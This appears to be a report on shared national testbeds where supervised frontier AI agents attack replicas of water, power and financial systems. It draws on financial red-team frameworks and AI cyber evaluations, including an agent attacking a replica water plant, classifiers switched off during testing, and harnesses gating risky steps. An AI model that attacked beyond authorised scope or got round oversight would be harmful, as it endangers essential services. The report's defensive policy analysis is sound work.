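# Shared national testbeds for AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure

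## What a shared attack testbed is and why AI has raised the question

A shared national testbed for AI-driven attacks is a central facility where frontier AI models, under human supervision, attack copies of power, water, financial or other essential systems so that many operators can learn from the results. A government hosts it or pays another body to do so. Security specialists have long attacked their own employers' networks to find weak points before real attackers do. AI systems can now plan and carry out much of an intrusion without a person directing each step.

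### Essential services and the controllers behind them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole society. Each government draws up its own list of critical sectors. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists 13 in the UK, including water, energy, transport and defence. Singapore has 11, according to its defence ministry, MINDEF (2025).

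Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and breakers. The most common device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. A fault in a PLC can flood a street or drain the pressure from a water main, whereas a fault in an office network usually results in the loss of data or working time.

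OT is also much harder to test than an office network. Industrial devices can react badly to unexpected traffic, and Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, points out that even a failed attack can interrupt an essential service. Many of the devices are old, and manufacturers stop issuing security patches for controllers that reach the end of their commercial life, a problem that the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) raises with water utilities. Installing an available patch may mean stopping the process, so the patch waits for the next planned shutdown. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) advises owners to try every update in a development environment first. That is sound advice for a large power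 company, but a town with one treatment plant is unlikely to have a separate system for testing.

### Red teams, ranges and AI agents

A red team is a group with permission to attack a system as a real adversary would, so that the defenders, or blue team, learn where they are weak. The test's scope is the written list of systems and actions it permits. Red teams often practise on a cyber range, an isolated network built as a target for training, testing or research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test AI models by setting them a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and letting them work at it over many steps.

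A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. By itself it only produces output for someone to read. It becomes an AI agent when it is connected to tools and can act over many steps without a person directing each one. The software that connects it, called the harness, gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and limits. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee by the head of an industry body for AI developers, separates an agent into the model, the harness, the environment in which it runs and the outside tools it can call. A test score measures all of these parts together, because the same model can do well with one harness and badly with another.

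Developers also put a cyber classifier, a filter that blocks hacking help, around many models. Official capability tests often run with the classifier switched off to measure what the model can do without restrictions. Real attackers can also get unrestricted models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, either lack such constraints or have constraints that users can easily remove.

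### Live attacks, replica attacks and tests of AI products

People use the words "testing" and "red-teaming" for exercises that carry quite different risks, and proposals for a national testbed often blur them.

In the first kind of exercise, a red team attacks an organisation's live systems with its permission. Financial regulators have the most experience with this, through CBEST in the UK and TIBER-EU in the European Union. The findings apply to the real system and include the mistakes its staff make, but any accidents also affect the real system, which is a serious drawback for a plant that unexpected traffic can halt.

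Attacking a replica removes that danger but leaves the question of how closely the copy matches the real system. In summer 2025 researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, set Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a model of a water-treatment plant that reproduces both the control network and the physical process. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL wrote a harness that turned plain-language instructions into chains of attack steps, with some of the tools built in advance. In one run a tool failed, and the agent finished the step with a different known technique. Defenders benefit because they can change a defence, run the same attack again and see whether the change helped. PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, but Anthropic gives no success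 rate across runs, so the project is best read as a proof of concept.

In tests of AI models that utilities want to deploy, the AI is the target rather than the attacker. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduces Mjölnir, a US platform that attacks models uploaded by utilities and vendors for grid planning or operations to see whether they misbehave or leak private data. Specialists in this work and specialists in network attacks have had little contact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 69 papers on network red-teaming, none of which described an attack on an AI component, and 99 on AI red-teaming, all of which did. The paper calls for the two communities to merge, since a real intruder will take the easiest way in.

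In this report, a shared national testbed means the replica kind. A government that pays for a platform like Mjölnir will learn whether a forecasting model is easy to fool, but nothing about whether an intruder could shut down a pumping station.

### How AI had changed the threat by 2026

AISI's measurements are the best official evidence on what the models can do. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, draws on them. Of the expert-level tasks in a set of 95 narrow hacking tasks, Anthropic's Mythos passed 68.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, passed 71.4%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, each model achieved a full takeover in some of its attempts. The bulletin puts the cost of one such attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, and at as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest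 models. The lower figure covers only the computation and does not mean that a cheap model would complete the attack.

There is less evidence on attacks against industrial targets, such as water plants, than against corporate networks. Sabin reports a test by Frenos, a security company, in which ten models planned attacks on industrial systems using information the researchers supplied. Three of the ten produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models did so in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The test covered only planning, and Frenos, which sells security testing to industrial firms, did not name the models. Its chief technology officer said a better harness could have raised the scores.

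*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that specialists who follow real intrusions think AI has cut the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but has not changed the basic way they get in. The joint advisory that five US agencies published in August 2026 fits this account. The agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in energy, water, manufacturing and other sectors, and judged that the attackers were mainly gathering information and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption.

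The summer's most visible attacks struck American water utilities. According to the FBI and EPA, utilities in at least seven states reported from 27 July 2026 that intruders had reached controllers exposed to the internet and locked operators out, and some sites flooded or lost pressure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added in an alert (CISA, 2026) that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

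Most of the damage was modest. In Braham, Minnesota, staff noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The town's water tower normally holds two days' supply, so nobody lost service. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that officials suspected hackers backed by Iran but had not confirmed it. The FBI and EPA notice does not mention AI. The July attacks show how exposed OT is but are weak evidence about AI attackers.

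In November 2026 Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by intruders using AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. No major disruption followed, and the agency did not name the victims.

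### Why operators might share one testbed

The simplest argument for a shared testbed is cost. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and nobody is going to build a replica of each one. Small operators used to have some protection because they were hardly worth a skilled attacker's time. Meserole expects that protection to fade as attackers automate more of the work.

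AI companies, by contrast, have the models but no treatment plants or substations. Anthropic writes that neither side could have run the PNNL experiment without the other.

The strongest reason for sharing a testbed is that operators buy the same equipment. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups, supplied by outside contractors, which may let an attacker repeat one success at many sites. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that when many institutions depend on the same code or supplier, a firm that finds a flaw gets only part of the benefit, so firms are likely to spend too little on looking for flaws.

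In an invented case, the example range, twelve utilities share one replica water-treatment plant, and nine of them use the same controller. A flaw in this controller would cost each of the nine $50,000 in expected damage, and finding it would take $200,000 of testing. No utility would pay $200,000 to save $50,000, but together the nine would save $450,000, so the search is worth making if somebody organises it. Split across all twelve members, the testing would cost under $17,000 each. The three utilities with other controllers may still object, since this discovery does nothing for them.

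### Why they might not

The example range would hold twelve utilities' network layouts, controller settings and unrepaired flaws, so a thief could get them all by breaking into one place. It would also store attack sequences known to work and run AI agents with their cyber classifiers switched off. The five agencies describe attackers who are already reading controllers' settings to understand their targets and refining their techniques against particular models of controller. A stolen testbed archive would save them that work. The agents are also a hazard. AISI published a technical report on a July 2026 incident that happened during an exercise in which seven models were run 122 times across two ranges.

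Some flaws found on the testbed will have no software fix. If a flaw is in a controller that its maker no longer supports, no patch will come, and the owners can only isolate or replace the device. Until they do, the testbed holds information that attackers could use.

A simpler objection is that the money would do more good elsewhere. The July 2026 intruders got in through controllers connected to the public internet, and the official remedies were to disconnect the devices and set proper passwords. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* covers a speech in which the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed many British incidents to a lack of basic security. A replica will also not reveal a modem that a contractor installed at a real pumping station and forgot to record.

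This objection is largely right about how attackers get in, but it is weaker on what happens next. The FBI and EPA found that the harm at each site depended on what the controller did, which model it was and whether staff could switch to manual operation. A replica is a good place to study all of that without risk to customers. The NCSC also expects attackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across national infrastructure, which would make what happens after entry matter more. Still, a government that can afford only one measure should probably disconnect the exposed controllers rather than build a testbed.

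### The nearest existing facilities

No public announcement from the United States, the United Kingdom or Singapore describes a standing facility where frontier models attack replicas of essential systems and many operators use the results. A classified facility could exist, as could one in another country.

Singapore's CIDeX exercise in 2025 trained defenders from all 11 critical sectors on both office and OT networks, with support from a university centre and a national research laboratory. But CIDeX is a periodic exercise for people, and MINDEF does not present it as a test of AI attackers. In Britain, AISI regularly runs frontier models on cyber ranges, but it does so to measure the models rather than the defences of particular utilities. The NCSC plans a more ambitious system called Cyber Shield, in which autonomous red and blue agents would look for weaknesses and defend networks in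 real time. *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a roadmap for the system, whose agents would work on live government and infrastructure networks rather than on copies.

The United States comes closest to having a shared national testbed. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir from testing AI products to testing what language models and agents can do in power systems and OT. Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the target environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The department intends it for utilities, grid operators and equipment vendors, and for both offensive and defensive questions. Stormbreaker covers only energy, and its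 announcement describes no system for collecting flaws in shared equipment and reporting them to every affected operator. PNNL's replica water plant is a closer match for the target, but the lab's work with Claude was a single research project with one developer's model, and any utility that wanted the same attack run against its own controllers would have had to arrange that separately.

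## Attacking live systems with permission: CBEST and TIBER-EU

Financial regulators have authorised attacks on live essential systems for more than a decade. The Bank of England and other UK regulators began CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU in 2018. Both programmes use threat-led penetration tests (TLPTs), in which hired testers copy the methods of real attackers. A shared national testbed would attack copies of systems, so it could do without some of the precautions. Its managers would still have to decide what the attackers may touch, who can stop the attack and who makes sure that flaws get repaired. Both programmes have detailed written rules on these points that a testbed could borrow.

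### One test from start to finish

The ECB's revised *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) assigns roles to five parties. The authority, usually a central bank or financial supervisor, has a cyber team that appoints a test manager for each test. The firm under test has a control team, the few employees who know about the test and can stop it. Everyone else who defends the firm, including staff at its suppliers, belongs to the blue team and must not know about the test until the attack is over. The firm also hires a threat intelligence provider, which studies who might attack it and how, and a red team, which carries out the attack.

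The firm runs the test and carries the risk. The test manager checks that the test follows the rules but is not responsible for the outcome. The ECB urges authorities to keep a firm's own supervisors out of the cyber team, so that the test remains a learning exercise.

A test starts when the authority notifies the firm in writing, and the firm then has up to six months to prepare. It picks a code name for everyone to use in place of its real name, and sets up secure channels. Then it writes the scope, which lists its critical or important functions, meaning those whose disruption would seriously harm its finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. The suggested maximum is ten functions. If the firm leaves a critical function out, it must explain why. For each system behind the listed functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers,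 such as gaining the power to alter a certain set of records. The firm's board approves the scope and the authority validates it. The flags are only in the listed systems, but the attackers may use any part of the firm's network as a way in.

The threat intelligence provider then spends four to six weeks studying the firm as an outsider would. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed technology and useful details that employees have posted online, and it profiles the groups most likely to attack. Its report contains at least three complete attack scenarios, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One may be a "scenario-X", which need not imitate a known attacker and can use methods that experts expect but have not yet seen.

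The red team takes another two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan. The plan lists permitted and forbidden methods and the points at which the testers may need help. It also sets a schedule for getting in, moving through the network and getting out. The control team and the test manager must both approve the plan and any later changes.

The covert attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers can improvise when a route fails, but they log every action and report to the control team and test manager at least once a week. Real attackers may have months to prepare and may ignore the law, so the control team can give testers who are stuck a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, if the test manager agrees. The leg-up is recorded. The control team is not supposed to hand over a flag or switch off a security control. If the blue team catches the testers, the control team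 can propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, attackers and defenders finish the scenario together, which is known as purple teaming.

The control team can pause or end the test at any time if it fears damage to a system. Its members are at the top of the firm's incident-reporting chain, so they hear of an alarm in time to stop colleagues from calling the police or alerting other banks. The handbook does not give the test manager the power to halt a test, but a test manager who finds that someone has cheated, or that the test is no longer secret or safe, can refuse to recognise it. The firm may then continue the test for its own benefit. If the control team and the test manager disagree on a serious matter, such as a departure from the scope, each can take it to senior staff in their own organisation.

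Once the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red team delivers its report within four weeks. The blue team writes its own, matching each step of the attack to whatever it noticed or logged. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two teams hold a replay, where they go through the scenarios step by step and discuss how far the red team could have got with more time. They then run a purple-team exercise on questions the attack left open.

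The firm then has eight weeks from the test manager's assessment of the two reports to produce a summary and a remediation plan. The plan gives the root cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The test is not graded pass or fail. The authority closes it with an attestation, a signed statement that the test met the requirements, which allows authorities in other countries to accept the result instead of ordering their own test.

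If preparation takes the full six months, the sequence lasts 62 to 65 weeks, not counting the time the test manager needs to assess the reports.

### The EU's duty to test, and pooled tests

Countries can still choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but testing is now compulsory for some firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms chosen by the authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) at least every three years, though an authority can ask for tests more or less often depending on the firm's risk. The European Commission's technical standards for these tests, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, took effect in July 2025 and set the criteria for selecting firms, the phases of a test and the qualifications of testers.

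The ECB had revised TIBER-EU that January to build in DORA's requirements. A firm that completes a TIBER-EU test therefore also complies with DORA's testing rules, provided it meets its authority's formal conditions. Firms usually ran TIBER-EU tests every three years already, because the tests are expensive and take a lot of staff time.

DORA also permits pooled tests. If an attack on a large technology supplier could harm its other customers or expose their data, the supplier can hire the testers itself, and several of its financial customers can share a single test directed by one of them. The ECB recommends keeping the number of parties small because coordination quickly becomes difficult. The firms must depend on substantially the same systems, and each control team makes its own risk assessment. One control team leads, and all the firms use the same red team.

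Pooled testing is a poor fit for the example range. A pooled test attacks a service that one supplier operates for many customers, whereas the nine utilities with the same controller each operate it separately, with their own settings and surrounding network. A live test at one utility might well uncover a flaw in the controller, but that utility would run all the risk and the other eight would learn nothing about their own settings. On a replica, the testers could load each utility's settings in turn.

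### How CBEST differs

CBEST works in much the same way but uses different terms. The control team is called a "control group" and a leg-up is called "de-chaining". The regulator has more control, since it picks the important business services for the test, and the firm then proposes the systems that support them. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* also gives more detail about the testers, who must come from companies that the Bank has accredited. These companies must employ people who have passed exams set by CREST, a professional body for security testers.

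| | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2014 | 2018, revised 2025 |
| How firms come to be tested | Regulator's request, own request, or after an incident | Authority's invitation or order, or own request |
| Attack phase | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks, after planning |
| Whole test | 9 to 12 months on average | 14 to 15 months if preparation takes the full six |
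| Testers | Accredited companies with certified staff | Outside testers, except in rare approved cases |
| Who can halt the attack | Control team, at any time | Control team, at any time |
| Formal end | Remediation plan, which the regulator then follows up | Attestation, which other authorities can recognise |

Two of CBEST's rules are worth copying in a shared testbed. First, a firm must tell CREST if its testers manipulate the results, and the testers must tell the regulator if the firm warns its defenders, leaves weak systems out of the scope or presses for a flattering report. A testbed with paying members would create the same incentives to cheat. Second, the regulator keeps checking the repairs after the test, often for six to twelve months and sometimes for longer.

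If a CBEST scenario ends in destruction, testers on live systems may go only as far as a position from which they could do the damage. The Bank of England accepts that this has less impact than a full test. On a replica, testers can carry the attack through to the damage itself, which is the step that matters to the public when the target is a pump or a breaker.

Most financial firms will never undergo a CBEST test. In 2024, UK regulators introduced STAR-FS for a wider range of firms. It uses the same secrecy and the same kind of control team, but the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024) makes CBEST's mandatory review of how well a firm gathers and uses threat intelligence optional. American supervisors concentrate instead on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a hypothetical attack, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show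 banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's latest annual summary, *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments. The testers succeeded with 469 "tactics", or about 36 per firm. In the catalogue the Bank uses, a tactic is the aim of a step in an attack, such as getting in or moving from one machine to another.

The Bank does not give the number of failed attempts, so the 469 successful steps cannot be turned into a success rate. The total is also not a count of flaws, since testers can use one weak password for several steps. CBEST's rules allow testers to receive help, and the total does not separate the steps they took after receiving it from those they managed unaided.

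The weaknesses behind these successes were mostly ordinary. Firms had left systems unpatched or badly configured. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and help desks did not properly check callers' identities. Many accounts had more access than their owners needed, and networks had too few internal barriers to slow an intruder. Monitoring often missed the early stages of an attack. Yet the firms rated their own threat intelligence work above target in all four areas assessed.

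Carl Hunt, a director at the consultancy Beyond Blue, said in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* that many of these issues had lasted for years. The tests may do little good, or the issues may recur because each year's report covers different firms. The published summaries do not follow individual firms over time, so they cannot show whether firms improved after being tested.

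The choice of firms also limits the findings. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm has a CBEST because the regulator listed it, because it asked for one or because something had already gone wrong. Firms with recent incidents will probably look worse than average, while volunteers may look better. The 13 could include both, and the report does not give the mix, so nobody can use it to estimate how many UK banks have weak passwords.

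The results are still good evidence that such weaknesses exist in large, closely supervised firms with money to spend on security. Smaller firms with less to spend are unlikely to do better, although CBEST did not test that.

Many of the weaknesses involve people. The most common scenarios in 2025 were attacks through a supplier, deception of staff and malicious insiders. A replica plant has no help desk or disgruntled employees unless someone adds them. A testbed's findings will therefore lean towards equipment and software, and its members will need another way to test their staff.

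### When the tester is an AI agent

In a TLPT, human testers could imitate an attacker who uses AI, or the red team could let an AI agent carry out some of the attack. TIBER-EU already allows for imitation through scenario-X, which is meant for methods that nobody has yet seen in use. Using an agent is harder because many of the safeguards depend on the tester being a person.

Vetting is the clearest example. CREST certifies individuals, and its exam for managers covers handling risks to live systems as well as breaking into them. The EU's technical standards set a minimum of five years' experience for the manager of an outside red team. If an AI agent carries out the attack, its human supervisors can still meet these requirements, but the agent has no comparable record. Any record it built up would soon go out of date, because developers replace models within months and a new harness can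 change how the same model behaves. A certificate for an agent would have to name the exact model and harness, and expire when either changed.

Before a TIBER-EU test, the testers attend a launch meeting on the rules of engagement. Their contracts forbid actions such as destroying equipment without authorisation, attacking systems outside the scope and bribing employees. An operator can put the same list into an AI agent's instructions, but TIBER-EU also relies on testers to be inventive when a route closes and to recognise when an improvised approach would break the rules. A human tester in doubt can telephone the control team, whereas an agent may go ahead unless its harness forces it to stop and ask. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) observes that recent incidents had shown how difficult agents are to control, both individually and in groups.

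Accountability does not carry over from human testers to AI agents. CREST's members accept an enforceable code of conduct, and a UK tester who attacks without permission may break the Computer Misuse Act. Human testers will be careful because they could lose their careers. An agent has nothing comparable at stake, so the company that runs it has to be responsible, and that company's contract and insurance must cover what the agent does.

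Providers in a TIBER-EU test must protect information at least as strictly as the firm itself does. If the agent's model runs on its developer's servers, the developer will receive details of the firm's network, so the control team would have to vet the developer and tell it about the secret test. The red team could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model might be less capable.

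Speed causes the most trouble for the control team. PNNL's agent cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from weeks to hours. If an agent can get from first entry to a flag in an afternoon, the attack will be over before the weekly progress meeting. The control team's right to halt the attack is of little use unless it can watch the agent in real time or the harness waits for approval before every risky step. Waiting for approval makes the test safer but hides how quickly a real attacker would have moved, which is what the firm most needs to know. On a replica, the agent can run at full speed, and the supervisors only have to make sure that it stays inside.

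A faster attacker would hardly shorten a TIBER-EU test. The 12 weeks of covert attack take up less than a fifth of a full-length test, and most of the rest is spent on scoping, hiring, planning and writing reports. Even if the attack took no time, the process would still last about a year. The three-year interval between tests is a bigger problem, because several generations of models could become available to anyone in that time. In its summary of the Bank of England's July 2026 stability report, UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, cites evidence from AISI that open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

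Repairs may take longer as well. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the governor of the Bank of England warns that firms may face a lasting rise in the number of flaws they must assess and fix, and that hurried patching can cause outages (Bailey, 2026). If an agent found ten times as many weaknesses as a human team, the eight weeks allowed for a remediation plan would probably be too short.

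Some of the original design carries over when AI agents replace human testers. TIBER-EU gives testers some help, called a leg-up, because they have less time than a real intruder, and an agent might need less of it. An agent's harness can also log every action automatically, which should improve the replay. A live test can surprise its defenders only once, but reruns on a testbed are fair comparisons because a fresh copy of an agent remembers nothing of the last attempt.

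However, Bailey reports evidence that the most advanced models still struggle to work reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. In 2025, CBEST's testers most often imitated capable state groups, organised criminals and insiders, and at least the state groups are known for patience. A quick but noisy agent would imitate these attackers poorly, and on a live system it might give the test away in its first week. For now, replacing the human red team with AI agents would lose much of what these tests measure.

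### What regulators planned in 2026

UK authorities took the threat seriously early in the year but moved cautiously on testing. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury judged in a joint statement, reproduced by RegAlert, that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. In his letter of 9 July, Bailey was more guarded about real attacks, pointing out that success in a simulated environment does not prove that a model could reliably break into a well-defended target. The two statements are compatible because a model can outdo a skilled person at individual tasks and still fail to complete a long intrusion unnoticed.

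Bailey also told the committee that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to several kinds of cyber and operational testing. He expected this work to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once, failures that spread through shared suppliers, and incidents that leave little time to respond. UK Finance reports that the programmes under consideration include CBEST and STAR-FS.

By late November the Bank had gone further by planning a different kind of exercise. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 operational resilience stress test will include threats from advanced AI, and that the authorities are also preparing an exercise on coordinating their response to simultaneous incidents. A stress test of this kind examines how firms would cope with disruption, without sending a red team into their networks. According to public statements,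 AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS were still under consideration at that point, and neither Bailey's letter nor UK Finance's summary mentions letting an AI agent carry out an attack.

*The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call*, by the financial consultancy Capco, describes a warning of 25 June 2026 in which the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, called frontier models with hacking skills a material change in risk. On 7 July the ECB wrote to the chief executives of banks asking for a comprehensive action plan with measures, resources and responsibilities. The request applies to banks and does not change TIBER-EU. A euro-area bank that wants to face an AI attacker in its next test can still propose one as its scenario-X, and may not need to wait for new rules.

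The British emphasis on many firms failing together exposes a gap in all these programmes. CBEST and TIBER-EU mostly attack one firm at a time, and authorities combine the lessons afterwards. The Bank shares its anonymous annual findings with firms that have not had a test, and the ECB runs a centre where national authorities can pool what they learn. Both arrangements spread general advice, such as storing passwords properly, but neither is designed to give nine operators of the same device test results showing how it fails.

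### Beyond finance

The ECB allows countries to extend TIBER-EU beyond banks to other sectors, and gives telecommunications and utilities as examples. But it designed the framework for organisations that matter to a whole country or to Europe and that already manage their technology well. Many water utilities do not fit that description.

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, comes closer to a shared programme. For coordinated preparedness testing, the European Commission chooses sectors from the EU's list of highly critical ones, which includes energy, transport, health and drinking water, and can fund tests through grants. National and EU bodies together write common risk scenarios and methods, and member states take part voluntarily. Common scenarios would let a country compare operators' results more easily than TIBER-EU's tailored scenarios do. They are also less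 realistic, because an attack written for a whole sector will not match any single operator's network exactly.

In the United States, Project Watershed 250 turned to water utilities in Texas in August 2026. The financial sector's model of covert testing is hard to apply to water. A covert test needs a control team that knows about it and a blue team that does not. At a small utility, the same two or three people may run the plant, look after the computers and answer the telephone at night, so once one of them has agreed to the test, hardly anyone is left to test without warning. Such a utility is also unlikely to be able to pay for two specialist companies and more than a year of preparation, attack and follow-up, and its equipment may not survive a mistake. Its operators could still take part in a replay of an attack on a replica and learn much of what a bank's blue team learns in the weeks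 after a test.

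## Choosing what to build: simulations, physical replicas and copies of real networks

A utility that cannot risk an attack on its own plant needs a stand-in, and the builder must decide how closely it should match the real plant, a property engineers call fidelity. The cheapest option is a simulation, a program that calculates what an attack would do. A virtual network runs real office software but imitates the industrial controllers, while a physical replica has real controllers that move real water or current. Builders can also copy one operator's system by loading its settings onto a virtual network or a replica.

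Higher fidelity usually costs more and makes tests slower to repeat. The same AI agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so a testbed has to run each attack many times and return everything to the same starting state before each run.

| | Cost and speed | Reset between runs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Cheapest, with very fast runs | Immediate | Which layouts and defences look promising | Any flaw its designers did not write in |
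| Virtual network with emulated controllers | Moderate, and one server can run several copies | Quick, from saved copies | Whether an agent can get through real software | Flaws in the controllers themselves, and physical damage |
| Replica with real controllers | Expensive and slow to build | Slow, since staff must check the equipment | How the equipment fails and what operators would notice | Other makes of controller, and full scale |
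| Copy of an operator's configuration | Extra engineering for every operator | Depends on the network or replica underneath | Whether that operator's settings would stop the attack | Anything the operator changed or failed to record |

### Simulations and virtual networks

A software simulation consists of a list of machines, the connections between them and a set of rules. When the attacker tries to steal a password, the program applies a rule to decide whether the theft succeeds. There is no real password or operating system, so a single computer can simulate a huge number of attacks. Researchers use these simulations to train automated defenders. One research platform, CybORG, can also run on real cloud machines, but *COHORT* (2026), a paper on replaying attacks against emulated networks, notes that the standard benchmarks built on CybORG use only the simulation.

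A simulation contains only the flaws that its designers thought of, so an AI agent cannot discover new ones in it. It is still a cheap way to compare two network layouts before buying equipment for either.

An emulated network runs real operating systems and applications on virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software on a larger computer. An attacker therefore has to carry out the actual steps of an attack. In *COHORT*, the attacker starts with access to one computer and a password for another, and must find the remaining machines, services and passwords itself. Emulated industrial equipment is less realistic. An emulated controller is a program that answers network messages as a PLC would. If an agent tells it to open a valve, it reports an open valve, but it may not freeze when a real controller would.

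The best-documented large example is the US National Cyber Range. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed it between 2009 and 2012, largely to automate the slow work of setting up tests. According to *DARPA Builds Cyber Range To Test Security Measures* (Rosenberg, 2010), programme manager Michael VanPutte did not want tests that took six months to run and another three to analyse. A $31 million contract paid for prototypes, and Defense Daily reports a further $10.8 million for trial operation.

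In *The National Cyber Range*, Christensen (2015), then the range's director, reported that automation had cut preparation from weeks or months to hours or days. The range could create networks of about 40,000 virtual machines and host four events at once at different levels of secrecy. After each event, its software wiped the equipment and returned it to a common pool, even if the test had released dangerous malware. Christensen does not say how long the wipe alone took.

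U.S. Cyber Range's *Range Platform*, a service for schools, lets teachers choose between environments that keep changes between sessions and environments that return to their original state. A testbed for AI agents should always reset fully between runs, because a password or program left behind by one agent would make the next run easier and the results could not be compared fairly.

The National Cyber Range also shows how a facility's users can change. DARPA meant it to serve industry and universities as well as government, and VanPutte said that the eventual operator would not necessarily be the Defense Department. The department's Test Resource Management Center took it over in October 2012. Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Unveils New National Cyber Range to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity* describes four sites that together cover aircraft, Air Force systems, ships and submarines, and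 the training of military cyber units. The center's *National Cyber Range Complex* now lists the department's own testing, training, experimentation and acquisition staff as its users, so a town's water utility would have no obvious way to get access.

The National Cyber Range's financial terms would suit a shared testbed. The Defense Department funds the range centrally, and customers pay only for their own staff, travel, special equipment and the systems they bring. According to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*, the customer owns the data from an event and decides whether anyone else may have it. That rule is reasonable for a weapons programme but would not suit a shared testbed. If the example range adopted it, one utility could keep quiet about a flaw in a controller that eight others also use.

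Estonia's range in Tallinn hosts Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams from NATO members and partner countries defend the networks of a fictional state against a live red team. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* uses the exercise to examine how language models could take over some of the defenders' work. A national testbed could put AI agents on both sides, but its staff would then find it harder to tell whether a result came from a strong attacker or a weak defender.

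### Replicas with real controllers

CISA's Control Environment Laboratory Resource (CELR) is the US government's main collection of industrial replicas. PNNL and Idaho National Laboratory, both Energy Department laboratories, run most of it. Huddleston (2023), in *S9 Presentations*, lists eleven platforms, including a hydroelectric dam, a chemical plant, a railway line, two pipeline compressor stations, and separate plants for drinking water and wastewater. PNNL has since added a seaport. Each platform is about the size of a ping-pong table, according to Ocean Science & Technology's *New Cybersecurity Platform to Protect U.S. Harbors*.

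The water plant has real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and controllers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory designed it to reproduce failures such as an overflowing tank, badly mixed or filtered water, and operators who lose track of what the plant is doing. It uses air in place of ozone, and LEDs in place of the ultraviolet lamps that would disinfect the water. An exercise can therefore show that an attacker has switched off disinfection, but not how unsafe the water would become or how soon.

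The choice of controller also limits the results. In Huddleston's list, the water plant uses a DirectLogic controller, and the only Siemens controller is in the chemical plant. The attackers in the five-agency advisory of August 2026 were working on Siemens controllers, and water was among the sectors affected. If the platforms have not changed since 2023, a water utility with Siemens equipment could study its process on one platform and its controller on another, but not the two together.

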